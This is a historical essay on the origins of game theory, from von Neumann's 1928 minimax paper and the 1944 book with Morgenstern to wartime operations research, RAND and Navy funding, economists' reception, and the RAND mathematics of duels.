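# The Origins and Institutional Context of Postwar Game Theory

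## From parlour games to a general theory, 1928 to 1944

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on other people's choices as well as his own. Chess and poker are the obvious examples, and bargains, price wars and duels have the same structure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* mentions James Waldegrave's discussion of the French card game Le Her in 1713, but the modern theory begins with a paper that the Hungarian mathematician John von Neumann published in German in 1928. In 1944 he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. In *Die konzeptionellen Grundlagen der Spieltheorie einst und jetzt*, the game theorist Reinhard Selten (2001) credits this book, more than the 1928 paper, with founding the field.

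After the Second World War game theory grew quickly, largely on money from the American armed forces. In the same years cybernetics, the study of feedback, control and communication in machines, animals and societies, took up some of the same questions and produced some of game theory's sharpest critics. The form of the theory may well reflect some military thinking, but its practice of defining the whole game in advance is older than the military funding. Before play begins, the theorist decides who the players are, what each can do, what each knows and what each stands to gain, and nothing the players do can add to that list.

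### What von Neumann counted as a game

In December 1926 von Neumann gave a talk on parlour games at the mathematics seminar in Göttingen. He published it in 1928 as *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"). He wanted to know how one of several players should play to get the best result he can. This is difficult because his result also depends on what the other players do, and they are just as selfish as he is.

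Before he could answer, von Neumann had to say what a game is. The historian of mathematics Tinne Hoff Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, goes through his definition, which has five parts:

- the number of chance events (a shuffle, a throw of the dice) and the number of decisions that players make; each of these events is a *move*
- the number of possible outcomes of each move, which is always finite
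- the probability of each outcome of each chance move
- for each decision, the player who makes it, and the earlier outcomes that he knows about at that point, which are his *information*
- for each player, a formula that turns the outcomes of all the moves into his gain or loss, his *payoff*

Von Neumann also required the players' payoffs to add up to zero, as they do when people play cards for money. With two players this gives a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Together with the list of players, the five parts make up the *rules of the game*, which are everything the players cannot change by playing.

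One can draw such a game as a tree, a form that Harold Kuhn later made standard. Suppose player A goes left or right, and player B then goes left or right. Each position is a fork, each option is a branch, and the payoffs are at the tips. The tree shows the order of the moves, and extra markings can show which positions a player cannot tell apart.

Von Neumann's main simplification was to replace each player's sequence of moves with a single choice of *strategy*, a complete plan for what to do in every situation the rules allow. In a game where A and then B each go left or right, B has four strategies if he can see A's move: always go left, always go right, copy A, or do the opposite of A. If he can't see it, he has only the first two. So a change in a player's information changes his *strategy set*, the list of all his strategies.

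Since each plan already covers every contingency, the players may as well pick their plans at the same time, without knowing what the others have picked. A clerk could then carry out the plans and report the result. Von Neumann also eliminated chance by replacing the actual payoffs with their averages over the chance moves. Each player then just picks the number of a strategy, and a table gives the average payoff to everyone. For two players the table is a grid, with one player's strategies as rows and the other's as columns, and game theorists call it the matrix form.

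The grid can be enormous. A player who might face ten different situations, with three options in each, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 strategies. Nobody could write out the grid for chess, but von Neumann only needed it to be finite.

A player can draw up a complete plan, however, only if he knows every situation that could arise and every option he would have in each. If a situation he has never conceived of could arise, his plan is incomplete and, by this definition, is not a strategy.

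### The minimax theorem

Von Neumann could not solve the general game in 1928, so he turned to the smallest interesting case, the two-player zero-sum game. In the example below, each number is what the column player pays the row player.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −2 | 1 |

A cautious row player looks for the worst that can happen in each row. He might lose 1 in row 1 and 2 in row 2, so he can guarantee himself at least −1 by playing row 1. The column player reasons the same way. He might pay 3 in column 1 and 1 in column 2, so he can guarantee paying no more than 1 by playing column 2. These guarantees leave the range between −1 and 1 unsettled, and further reasoning does not settle it. If the column player expects row 1, he plays column 2. Expecting that, the row player switches to row 2. The column player then prefers column 1, which leads the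 row player back to row 1.

In some games the two cautious figures are equal, and no further analysis is needed. For the other games, von Neumann let the players choose at random. He pictured a player fixing the probability of each number in an urn and then drawing one. Choosing this way is called a *mixed strategy*.

Let the row player choose row 1 with probability p. His average payoff is 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 against column 1 and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against column 2. As p grows, the first payoff rises and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is highest when they are equal. Setting 5p − 2 = 1 − 2p gives p = 3/7. The row player therefore plays row 1 three times in seven and row 2 four times in seven, and he averages 1/7 whichever column his opponent chooses.

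The column player can make the same calculation. If he plays column 1 with probability q, he pays on average 4q − 1 against row 1 and 1 − 3q against row 2. Both averages equal 1/7 when q = 2/7. Since the row player can guarantee an average of 1/7 and the column player can keep him from averaging more, 1/7 is the *value of the game*.

The minimax theorem states that the two figures always meet in this way. Write g(i, j) for the payoff in row i and column j, ξ for the row player's list of probabilities and η for the column player's. The average payoff is h(ξ, η) = Σ g(i, j) ξᵢ ηⱼ, summed over all rows and columns. Then, for every finite two-person zero-sum game,

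max over ξ of min over η of h(ξ, η) = min over η of max over ξ of h(ξ, η).

The left side of this equation can never exceed the right, so the hard part is proving that it is never smaller. Von Neumann proved this for a wider class of functions than h, and Kjeldsen follows his proof line by line. He first reduced the problem to one variable for each player. For any choice by one player, the other's best replies then form an interval, and so do the first player's best replies to those replies. Von Neumann showed that some choice must lie inside the interval that it generates in this way. At that point neither player can do better by changing their choice, and the two sides of the equation are equal. A modern reader sees this as a fixed-point argument, of the kind that John Nash later used to define an equilibrium for any number of players. Kjeldsen doubts that von Neumann saw it that way in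 1928, and she finds no mention of fixed points in the paper.

The French mathematician Émile Borel had published on games before von Neumann, in the early 1920s, though he could not prove the minimax theorem. Von Neumann wrote that he learned of Borel's notes only while reading the proofs of his own paper. Kjeldsen believes him, reasoning that if he had known of Borel's work all along, he would hardly have waited until May 1928 to send a priority notice to the Academy of Sciences in Paris.

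The row player is guaranteed 1/7 only on average, and he may still lose 2 in any single play. Against a foolish opponent who always picks column 1, the mixture still averages 1/7, although he could win 3 every time by staying with row 1. Critics have therefore called the solution too defensive. With the mixture, however, he needs no opinion about his opponent's character or intelligence, and he can even announce his probabilities without harm.

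### One more column

The row player needs a complete list of his opponent's options. Suppose the column player turns out to have a third option, which makes the row player lose 1 whatever he does.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

The column player can limit the row player to −1 by playing column 3 every time. The row player can still guarantee himself −1 by playing row 1. So the value of the game has dropped from 1/7 to −1, and the row player, who had a slight advantage, now loses one unit per play.

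The theorem holds for both grids, and each has its value. But 1/7 is no longer a forecast of what the row player will get, because it came from a minimum over two columns and was a guarantee against only those two.

The old mixture of 3/7 and 4/7 is still as good as any other in the larger game, because no mixture can beat −1 there. The row player misjudged what he could expect to win, but he had no reason to play differently. This won't hold for every third column. Suppose the third column instead gives him 0 in row 1 and −3 in row 2. His best plan is now to play row 1 four times in five, which guarantees −3/5, and if he keeps the old mixture he can lose 12/7 on average. An extra option for the opponent can never raise the value of the game, since the minimum is then taken over a longer list, but the row player cannot work out from the first grid alone how far the value will fall.

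### Rules that bind and strategies that do not

The book of 1944 keeps the definitions of 1928 and draws the line between rules and strategies very firmly. Rules bind absolutely. A player who breaks one has not made a bad move, because he is no longer playing the game that those rules describe. A strategy, on the other hand, is the player's own affair, and he may adopt any that the rules allow. (The vocabulary can mislead here. In their first chapter von Neumann and Morgenstern also describe a strategy as a "set of rules" for a participant, but they mean instructions that he gives himself.)

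The *fixed-rules assumption* is what this line amounts to once it is spelled out. Four things are in place before play and stay as they are:

- *The players.* Nobody joins or drops out, and any alliance draws its members from the original list.
- *The strategy sets.* Each player picks from a list that is complete from the start.
- *The information.* The model lays down who will learn what, and at which point.
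- *The payoffs.* Every possible outcome already has its number for every player.

A player may still not know how the dice will fall, what cards his opponent holds or whether his opponent is bluffing. His opponent's choice may surprise him badly, but he knows in advance every option his opponent could choose.

A modeller can write a change of rules into the game if somebody has thought of the change in advance. If the players may vote to raise the stakes, the vote becomes a move in a larger game with fixed rules of its own. John Harsanyi later dealt similarly with players who are unsure of the rules. This method doesn't help with the third column above if neither the row player nor the modeller knew that it was there. The theory of 1928 and 1944 therefore requires both that the modeller's list is complete and that the players know the list.

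A player using mixed strategies has to compare average payoffs, but an average of sums of money may be a poor guide to what he wants. Few people would exchange a secure living for an even chance of twice as much or nothing. In the first chapter, von Neumann and Morgenstern avoid this problem by assuming that everyone seeks money, that it can be divided and transferred freely, and that it stands for whatever satisfaction people want. They call their standpoint on the question "mainly opportunistic".

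An appendix to the second edition, of 1947, gives a better answer, the theory of *expected utility*. The worst outcome is assigned the number 0 and the best the number 1. An outcome in between gets 0.6 if the person is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of the worst. In its usual modern form, the theorem has four conditions: the person can rank any two prospects, the rankings are not circular, a small enough change in probability does not reverse a strict preference, and mixing the same third prospect into two others does not reverse their order. A person who meets these conditions behaves as if he were maximising the average of his utility numbers. The averages in the minimax theorem therefore make sense whether or not people dislike risk. The theorem does not explain where preferences come from, and they are fixed before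 play, like everything else on the list.

### Several social orders under one set of rules

With three players, alliances become possible, and most of the 1944 book deals with them. Suppose any two of three players, A, B and C, can join forces, take one unit of money from the third and divide it as they please. No division is safe. If A and B take the unit from C and halve it, C can offer B slightly more than half to change sides, A can then outbid C, and so on.

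Von Neumann and Morgenstern call a division of the proceeds an *imputation*. One imputation *dominates* another if some group of players all prefer it and can bring it about by themselves. As the bidding among A, B and C shows, domination can run in a circle, with x beating y, y beating z and z beating x, so there may be no single division that beats all the others. They regard this as a true feature of social life and do not try to define it away. They define a *solution* as a set of divisions in which no division dominates another and, for every division outside the set, some division inside dominates it.

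In the example, one solution consists of three divisions: (½, ½, −1), (½, −1, ½) and (−1, ½, ½). Only one player gains from a switch between any two of these, and he cannot force it alone. Any other division leaves at least two players with less than ½, and those two can do better by joining up and taking ½ each.

The same game has other solutions. One is the set of all divisions that give C exactly 0, from (1, −1, 0) to (−1, 1, 0). Within this set, any gain for A is a loss for B, so no pair agrees to switch. If a division outside the set gives C more than 0, A and B together get less than 0, and both can gain by reducing C's payoff to 0. If it gives C less than 0, C can get back to 0 by offering A or B a better deal. This set is therefore stable too, although it describes a very different society, in which C's payoff is fixed and only A and B bargain over theirs. The rules don't single C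 out, so a convention could just as well have fixed the payoff of A or B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern read each solution as a "standard of behavior", a way of arranging things that is stable as long as people generally accept it. They require every game to have a solution and write that the theory would need a fundamental change if one did not, but they admit that they have no general proof that solutions always exist. They accept that a game can have several solutions, because the same physical background can support different established orders, which may contradict each other. They decline to choose between these orders by a principle of justice, because their stated problem is to find "where the equilibrium of forces lies".

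Von Neumann and Morgenstern explain in a footnote that, for a game, the physical background simply means the given rules. Customs, norms and alliances can therefore vary within the theory while the rules stay fixed. This is the closest the book comes to a game that changes, and it is not very close, because the rules already determine the list of divisions from which any standard must draw. The theory also cannot describe how a society moves from one standard to the next. They call it "thoroughly static" and leave the dynamics to others.

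### Chess, axioms and exile

The historian Robert Leonard (2006), in *From Chess to Catastrophe*, explains in two stages why von Neumann built the theory this way. In the first, game theory grew out of conversations about chess. Early in the twentieth century, Central European mathematicians, psychologists, philosophers and novelists discussed the game and its masters with great seriousness. The writings of one master, the German mathematician Emanuel Lasker, already hinted that chess was a picture of society. Von Neumann came from this world. He grew up in an assimilated Jewish banking family in Budapest and was one of several thousand Jewish students who went abroad after Hungary restricted their access to its universities in 1920.

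Von Neumann then more or less dropped the subject for over a decade. A model of economic growth that he presented in 1932 uses the minimax principle, but Leonard thinks the continuity this suggests between the paper and the book is an illusion. Kjeldsen's reading leaves room for a slight connection. When the growth model appeared in print in 1937, von Neumann remarked in a note that its solution was oddly connected with his old problem about games, so he still had the mathematics in mind even if he had lost interest in the players.

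The second stage is political. Historians usually attribute von Neumann's return to games to his meeting with Morgenstern, who had just emigrated from Vienna. Leonard agrees that Morgenstern was an essential partner but thinks events in Hungary also mattered. At the end of the 1930s the Jews of Budapest, including von Neumann's own family, faced upheaval, exile and suicide. His letters from these years to the physicist Rudolf Ortvay are full of politics and human motives. In May 1940 he told Ortvay that resentment explained a good deal, but that one should not forget "selfishness, wrapped in a veneer of principles and ethics". Von Neumann had seen one social order collapse and had reason to ask what keeps any of them stable. Leonard connects his frame of mind in these years with the part of the book that deals with coalitions and rival social orders.

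The letters make the second stage persuasive, at least as an explanation of why von Neumann returned to the subject when he did. But his turn towards society was less sudden than Leonard's two stages suggest. In the 1928 paper, he had already remarked in an aside that mutual influence among selfish players is typical of all social events. He also claimed that any event may count as a game, "given the external conditions and the participants in the situation".

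In another account, which Kjeldsen finds convincing, the historian Philip Mirowski traces the 1928 paper to David Hilbert's programme in Göttingen, which aimed to put every branch of mathematics on explicit axioms. Between 1925 and 1928 von Neumann published three papers on axioms for set theory, one on Hilbert's theory of proof and seven on the foundations of quantum mechanics. On this account, parlour games would have been one more subject to axiomatise. The two accounts are compatible, since talk about chess can explain why von Neumann chose the subject and Hilbert's programme can explain how he treated it.

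On either account, the fixed-rules assumption can be explained without military influence. Parlour games have settled rules, and an axiomatic treatment starts by listing its assumptions. The theorem gives another reason to fix the rules, because a maximum or a minimum is defined only over a specified set. It is hard to say which of these reasons mattered most to von Neumann, and he may never have thought of the assumption as a choice. All three were present in Göttingen by 1926, well over a decade before the American armed forces had any interest in the theory. In the original German, the paper's opening sentence has the players sit down to "ein gegebenes Gesellschaftsspiel", a *given* parlour game, but the 1959 English translation omits the word "given".

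## Wartime research and the military sponsors, 1942 to 1950

Von Neumann and Morgenstern finished their book during the war, but they wrote it for economists. Kjeldsen (2003), in *New Mathematical Disciplines and Research in the Wake of World War II*, finds no mention of military uses in Morgenstern's diaries and no sign that game theory contributed much to the war effort. She cites Leonard for two possible exceptions, both in the Navy's antisubmarine group. The armed forces mostly wanted scientists of this kind to do *operations research*, the quantitative study of how to use the forces and equipment they already had. This work brought together many of the people who later secured funding for game theory.

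### The search for submarines

Operations research began in Britain with radar. An exercise in July 1938 showed that radar could detect aircraft, but that the air defence system as a whole still fell far short of what was needed. A. P. Rowe, who ran the radar research station at Bawdsey, therefore proposed research on how people used the system, separate from research on the equipment. The American Navy formed a group for antisubmarine warfare in April 1942. According to the Operations Research Group's *ORG Summary Report* (1945), Captain W. D. Baker of the Atlantic Fleet asked for the group, and Columbia University ran it under a government contract. Philip Morse, a physicist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led it. According to HistoryNet, he recruited half a dozen colleagues in two months, some of them from other secret projects. By June the group was in Washington,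 attached to the staff of Admiral King, the head of the Navy.

Morse later wrote the textbook, *Methods of Operations Research* (1951), with the chemist George Kimball, a colleague from the group. *Methods of Operations Research* starts with soldiers queuing to clean their mess kits. There were two tubs for washing and two for rinsing, but washing took three times as long. An analyst suggested using three of the four tubs for washing and one for rinsing, and on most days the queue disappeared.

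Their submarine work followed the same pattern with more arithmetic. Suppose that aircraft spend T hours searching an area of A square miles, that the area contains about N submarines, and that the crews make C sightings. The *operational sweep rate* is then

Q = (C × A) / (N × T)

in square miles per hour, which is the area that one plane effectively searches in an hour. The analysts compared it with a theoretical rate of 2Rv, where R is the distance at which the crew can spot a submarine and v is the speed of the plane. A patrol plane flew at about 150 knots, and its crew could see a surfaced submarine about 10 miles away, so it should have swept 2 × 10 × 150 = 3,000 square miles an hour.

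Most German submarines in the Atlantic had to cross the Bay of Biscay, where the British searched an area of 130,000 square miles. In early 1942 their planes' sweep rate was only about 300 square miles per hour, a tenth of the theoretical rate. With 13 submarines in the Bay, a plane would sight one for every 33 hours of flying, instead of one every 3⅓ hours.

Morse and Kimball worked in "hemibels", factors of about 3, and thought that an operation within a factor of 3 of its theoretical best was hardly worth tinkering with. A factor of 10 needed explaining. When air patrols fell that far short in finding submarines, part of the reason was that the submarines stayed under water for much of the day, when most of the patrols flew. This could account for a factor of 5, and the remaining factor of 2 was perhaps due to tired lookouts.

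Over the next two years each side kept changing its equipment:

| Period | What changed | Sweep rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1942 | British planes with radar and searchlights begin to attack at night | Rises at first |
| Late summer 1942 | German submarines carry receivers that pick up the British L-band radar | Falls to about a fifth |
| First half of 1943 | British planes get S-band radar, which these receivers cannot detect | Returns to its earlier level by midsummer |
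| Autumn 1943 | German submarines get S-band receivers | Falls to the low of the previous autumn |

A theorist would have needed both radars and both receivers in the table from the beginning to treat this contest as a single game with fixed rules. The analysts worked without such a table, recalculating the sweep rate every month. If the rate suddenly changed when their own side had done nothing new, they suspected that the enemy had done something new.

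In another region, planes did three-quarters of their flying close to shore and less than 1 per cent in the outermost zone, although an hour of flying in the outermost zone produced ten times as many sightings. The planning officers had seen most of the sightings come from inshore because most of the flying was there. Morse and Kimball calculated that moving 2,000 hours a month to the outer zone would roughly double the sightings for the whole region, if the submarines did not change their tactics. After the Navy spread its flying more evenly, the submarines in the outer zone became warier, and sightings there fell to 4 or 5 per thousand hours. That was still about three times the inshore figure, so flying in the outer zone remained more productive even though the assumption about tactics had proved wrong.

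The analyst took the planes and radar as given, since developing better ones was someone else's job. He also took the mission as given and, at least during a calculation, the enemy's habits. He had more say over the measure of success. For instance, submarines sank about the same number of ships per attack whether a convoy was large or small, but large convoys lost a smaller share of their ships. The analysts used the share lost as their measure and recommended larger convoys. But a commander could have aims that the chosen measure left out. Inshore patrols, for example, had uses besides finding submarines. This is one reason Morse and Kimball insist that the analyst should not make the decision himself.

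### Weaver's panel and "military worth"

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the civilian agency for war research, did not create an Applied Mathematics Panel until the end of 1942. The engineer Vannevar Bush ran the OSRD, and its leaders came from engineering, physics and chemistry. They passed over the mathematical societies and gave the panel to Warren Weaver, a former mathematics professor who directed the natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation. Karl Compton, the president of MIT, told Weaver that the societies' own committee had been ineffective, he thought because it was "too 'pure'".

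Bush was reluctant to have OSRD take on operations research. OSRD's scientists stayed civilians and worked under contract in universities and companies, which protected them from military command, whereas operations analysts had to work beside the officers they advised. Several of Bush's section heads, including Weaver, disagreed, and Bush gave way in October 1943. Training mathematicians for operations research became one of the Panel's best-known successes. About half of the people in Morse's antisubmarine group were mathematicians.

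The network was small. The Princeton topologist Albert Tucker describes his part in it in an interview in *The Princeton Mathematics Community in the 1930s* (Tucker 1985). From 1941 he was deputy to Merrill Flood on a gunnery project, where the statistician George Brown found a way of ranging naval guns that got as close to the target in five rounds as the old method did in six. The Navy summoned Flood and Tucker to Washington the next day and later changed its doctrine. Tucker then became an assistant to Samuel Wilks, who led the Panel's statistical group at Princeton, and looked after a two-person project at Columbia. One of the two was John Williams, who soon afterwards led the mathematicians at RAND, where Flood and Brown also went on to work.

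These people all needed a way to compare gains and losses of different kinds, which sweep rates could not provide. Losses are easy to compare between similar forces. In 1943 and 1944, for example, American fighter pilots in the Pacific shot down about ten Japanese fighters for each one they lost. It is harder to say how many merchant ships a submarine is worth, and Morse and Kimball call such comparisons "vexing". Weaver called the missing quantity *military worth*, a common scale for how much different weapons, targets and operations contribute to winning a war. Klein (2007) treats it as the quantity to maximise in warfare, as profit is in a market.

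Weaver was also enthusiastic about a mathematical theory of combat by L. B. C. Cunningham, the head of Britain's Air Warfare Analysis Section. As *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* explains, theorists like Cunningham could get fairly reliable data from analysts in the field and correct their assumptions.

Military worth would supply the payoffs that game theory takes as given. The theory has no means of producing them, and the Air Force, the Navy and the President might well rank the same outcomes differently.

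### Project RAND

General Henry Arnold, the commander of the Army Air Forces, worried that the scientists would scatter as soon as the war ended. In the autumn of 1945 he arranged a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company for long-range research on future weapons, under the name Project RAND (from "research and development"). Work began in Santa Monica, California, in 1946. By late 1947 Douglas feared that the connection would create a conflict of interest when it bid for Air Force hardware contracts. RAND therefore became an independent non-profit corporation in May 1948, with starting capital from the Ford Foundation, and took over the contract from Douglas in November.

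*How Rand Invented The Postwar World*, in Invention & Technology, describes RAND as having departments much like a university's, including mathematics, physics, economics and psychology. Williams headed the mathematics section, which was at first called Evaluation of Military Worth. Evaluating military worth evidently required more than mathematics, and in September 1947 RAND held a conference of social scientists in New York. RAND's catalogue entry for the transcript, *New York Conference of Social Scientists* (1948), calls the meeting the first step towards a social science programme.

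Most of the first mathematicians at RAND came from Weaver's panel, including Williams, Olaf Helmer, Edwin Paxson and Meyer Girshick. Weaver and Wilks served as consultants. Kjeldsen describes the RAND mathematicians as the first established group of game theorists. They held long summer sessions on the subject and kept in close touch with Princeton.

Von Neumann was a consultant too. During the war he had advised the Army's ballistics laboratory, the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance and the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos, and afterwards he also sat on the advisory board of the Office of Naval Research. He therefore advised both of the organisations that were about to pay for most of the work on his theory. Few people were better placed to recommend that work, though his advisory roles do not show that he directed it.

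Morse and Kimball say that operations can be studied scientifically because they repeat, and Morse's submarine analysts had new reports every month. No such reports existed for a nuclear war between continents, so RAND's analysts had to assume what the weapons would do and how the enemy would use them.

Part of game theory's appeal may have been that an analyst could find a minimax strategy without forecasting the enemy's choice. The analyst still had to list all the enemy's options, and RAND had fewer ways than the wartime analysts of discovering that one was missing.

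In a briefing from the mid-1950s, RAND said that it guided its research programme by the "observed" as well as the expressed requirements of the Air Force. The word "observed" left RAND some room to choose its own research, since RAND could identify those requirements itself.

### The Navy's money at Princeton

The Navy set up the Office of Naval Research (ONR) in 1946. For the next four years ONR was the main source of government money for American research, because Congress did not create a civilian National Science Foundation until 1950. ONR kept Bush's wartime arrangement of contracts with individual scientists at universities. Its criteria for funding a project included the training it would give young researchers and the project's possible value to the Navy, present or future.

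ONR chose Mina Rees to run its mathematics programme. She had taught at Hunter College before becoming Weaver's assistant at the Panel (Albers and Alexanderson, *Mina Rees*, give the dates). At first she doubted that mathematicians would let the armed forces pay for their research in peacetime, and she worried that the Navy would neglect pure mathematics. In January 1948 she announced that ONR was committed mainly to fundamental research but would naturally look first to applied directions. Applied work and computing devices received four-fifths of the yearly spending on mathematics, though more than a third of the contracts were for projects with theoretical aims. Theoretical projects needed less money because a theorist with two students cost much less than a computer.

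The contract that mattered most for game theory started small. George Dantzig, a mathematician with the Air Force, was working on *linear programming*, the problem of getting the most out of limited resources when all the relations are linear. In the autumn of 1947 he took it to von Neumann, who saw almost at once that it resembled the problem facing a player in a two-person zero-sum game. Dantzig returned to Princeton in the spring of 1948, looking for a university to study the mathematics. He met Tucker by accident and explained linear programming to him in five minutes. Tucker said that it seemed connected to the topology of networks, and this "rash remark", as he calls it, led to him being put in charge of the project.

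The Air Force had meant to pay for Tucker's project but had no research office. ONR already had a contract at Princeton with the topologist Solomon Lefschetz, so the quickest solution was to attach the project to it. Work began in the summer of 1948 with two graduate students, David Gale and Harold Kuhn, who were to find out exactly how linear programs and zero-sum games are related.

In Rees's account, by contrast, her staff realised that Dantzig's results could cut the cost of the Navy's logistics and told the admiral responsible. He called in everyone concerned with supply, and ONR set up a separate Logistics Branch. Tucker was explaining how the project came to Princeton and Rees why the Navy wanted it, so both may well be right. Either way, the Navy had a practical reason to fund the project, and it did so until 1972, according to the encyclopedia entry *Tucker, Albert William*.

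Martin Shubik came to Princeton in 1949 to study game theory and got to know Tucker's group well. In his memoir, *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955* (2017), he recalls that nobody in the mathematics department much cared which part of mathematics a person worked on, provided he could convince a senior member that it was interesting and that he did it well. At tea, the students played chess and go and invented their own games. One was So Long, Sucker, in which a player needs allies to win but must betray one of them at some point. John Nash once double-crossed John McCarthy, later a founder of artificial intelligence, and McCarthy used his few remaining moves to take revenge. Nash complained that McCarthy had no right to be annoyed, since he could have predicted the betrayal with an easy calculation.

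Shubik admits that he wrote his memoir largely from memory and that others would tell it differently. He also describes a department where most people had no special interest in games, and the contract may have felt different to those responsible for it. But his account agrees with the publications. About half of the papers in the volumes of *Contributions to the Theory of Games*, which appeared from 1950 on, came from ONR contracts and the other half from RAND, and many are plain mathematics.

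### The economists

Economists, the book's intended readers, were less interested. Princeton University Press wanted an outside subsidy of $4,000 before it would print the book, though Shubik concedes that the manuscript was extremely large. Morgenstern's seminar had four students when Shubik took it. When von Neumann presented his growth model, most of the economists could hardly keep from yawning. The book received favourable reviews, including one by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, but Morgenstern's diaries describe colleagues who were indifferent at best and sometimes hostile.

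The department's economists had arguments as well as prejudices against game theory. Jacob Viner, one of the best known, liked to ask how a theory that could not even solve chess could help with economic life, which is much more complicated. He had a point, because the theory shows that chess has a value but does not provide a way to calculate it. Shubik, however, wanted a language for describing exactly who can do what and who knows what, and a theory can provide that without solving chess.

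Many economists had a more technical objection to the book's theory of coalitions, which assumed that players could freely transfer satisfaction to one another. They thought this assumption made the theory useless for their purposes. In 1953 Shubik and his fellow student Lloyd Shapley pointed out that the theory did not need the assumption, which von Neumann and Morgenstern had adopted to make the calculations manageable.

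Shubik also blames the link with linear programming for economists' neglect of game theory. He writes that for years operations research textbooks gave game theory a perfunctory chapter and treated it and linear programming as one subject, while economics textbooks left it out almost completely. If he is right, the connection that attracted Navy funding may have helped to keep economists away. His portrait of the department is probably too harsh, since he was Morgenstern's student and had reason to feel slighted after an economist failed a term paper of his that *Econometrica* had just accepted. He found the political scientists more open to new ideas.

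### Who chose the problems

Historians disagree about how military money affected American science. Hounshell (1997) describes a dispute between Paul Forman, who held that the money had distorted research, and Roger Geiger and Daniel Kevles, who contested this. Mirowski (2001), in *The Military, the Scientists, and the Revised Rules of the Game*, complains that hardly anyone has asked the obvious question "Who pays?" about postwar economics.

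The Navy and the Air Force paid for most research in game theory, and they favored some fields over others. The Office of Naval Research spent most of its mathematics budget on applied work, and it created a logistics branch because the research promised to make logistics cheaper. Mathematicians wanted something different from a civilian sponsor. *Mathematics and the National Science Foundation* (1950) calls for grants to individuals on merit alone, "without regard to field of research".

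The funding also led researchers to change fields. Tucker had trouble returning to topology after the war, joined the project when it came along, and from then on worked mostly on linear programming and related subjects. He joined by choice, because the topology of networks had caught his interest, but the project would not have existed without a sponsor.

The sponsors' influence is harder to find within the field. Kuhn and Tucker later extended linear programming to nonlinear problems, and Kjeldsen finds that they did this to generalise a theorem rather than to solve a practical problem.

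Mirowski also argues, as Kjeldsen reports it, that game theory ended up with the military because economists' indifference led von Neumann to look for another home for it. Both the indifference and von Neumann's military posts are documented, but the connection between them is an inference about his motives. He had already been a military adviser for years, so he could easily have thought of the Air Force even if economists had been interested.

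In *The World the Game Theorists Made*, Erickson (2015) puts more weight on the theory's usefulness as a common language for strategists, biologists and social scientists. That would explain why it spread so widely, but not why the armed forces were the first to fund it.

Shubik remembers a good deal of work on two-person zero-sum games and found it of little use for economics. Mathematicians had their own reasons to prefer these games, because von Neumann had a complete theory of them and they were linked to linear programming. The amount of work on them is therefore not clear evidence of the military sponsors' influence, even though the games resemble war. The Navy's support also did not confine Tucker's students to zero-sum games. Nash was one of those students when he worked out his equilibrium, which also covers games that are not zero-sum.

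## Duels, allocations and equilibria: the mathematics of 1948 to 1954

Between 1948 and 1954, mathematicians at RAND and Princeton worked out much of the game theory that textbooks still teach. Some of it began with military problems, such as when a fighter should fire at a bomber. Other results, including Nash's equilibrium, could have appeared in the same form without any military interest in the subject. Shubik thinks RAND was probably at least as important as Princeton in these years, and he singles out its work on duels and on stochastic games, in which the players' choices move them from one game to another.

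### When to fire

David Blackwell, a mathematician who worked at RAND in the late 1940s, recalled that the theory of duels began in conversation. *David Blackwell and the Theory of Duels*, a teaching sheet from the AYE Conference, quotes his account. Two people, each with one bullet, walk towards each other and must decide when to shoot. Anyone who misses is "required to continue advancing". Blackwell and his colleagues solved the problem in about a day.

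Let time t run from 0, when the duellists are too far apart to hit each other, to 1, when neither can miss, and suppose a shot at time t hits with probability t. A duellist scores 1 if he alone survives, −1 if only his opponent does, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose first that both duellists can hear the shots. If one fires at t and misses, his opponent can wait until time 1 and kill him. Firing first at t is therefore worth t − (1 − t) = 2t − 1, and letting the opponent fire first at t is worth 1 − 2t. Before t = 1/2 it is better to let the opponent fire first, and after t = 1/2 to fire first oneself. So both should fire at t = 1/2, and the value of the game is 0. If one man is the better shot, both should fire when their chances of hitting add up to 1.

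Blackwell then had the idea of silencing the guns. A duellist who is still alive can no longer tell whether his opponent has already fired and missed. Waiting until 1/2 stops working, because an opponent who expects it can fire just before, without revealing a miss, and gain about 1/4 on average. An opponent can exploit any fixed firing time he expects, so the duellists have to choose their times at random.

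To find the right probabilities, suppose the opponent draws his firing time y from a density f on some interval from a to 1, with mean m. A duellist who fires at x expects

- x − (1 − x)y if he fires first, since he must miss before his opponent's shot matters
- (1 − y)x − y if he fires second

Averaged over y, his payoff is x − m + x(m − 2G(x)), where G(x) is the integral of y f(y) from a to x. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0, and every firing time in the interval should give a payoff of 0. Solving for G gives G(x) = (1 + m)/2 − m/(2x), and differentiating gives f(x) = m/(2x³). At x = 1 the integral must equal the mean, m, so m = 1/2. At x = a it must be 0, so a = 1/3. Each duellist should therefore draw his firing time t from the density 1/(4t³) between 1/3 and 1.

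Firing at a time x before 1/3 against this mixture gives an expected payoff of (3x − 1)/2, which is negative. The density falls steeply, so the shot comes before time 1/2 with probability 5/8, and duellists on the whole fire earlier when the guns are silent.

The Air Force paid for this work through RAND, and the papers varied the weapons one feature at a time. Bellman and Blackwell's *A Bomber-Fighter Duel* (1949) pits a fighter with a single burst of rockets against a bomber that fires intermittently. Quade's *The Duel with Time of Flight Not Zero* (1949) accounts for the time that shots take to arrive. Shapley's *Note on Duels with Continuous Firing* (1949) proves that in certain duels the players do not need mixed strategies if they can vary their rate of fire continuously.

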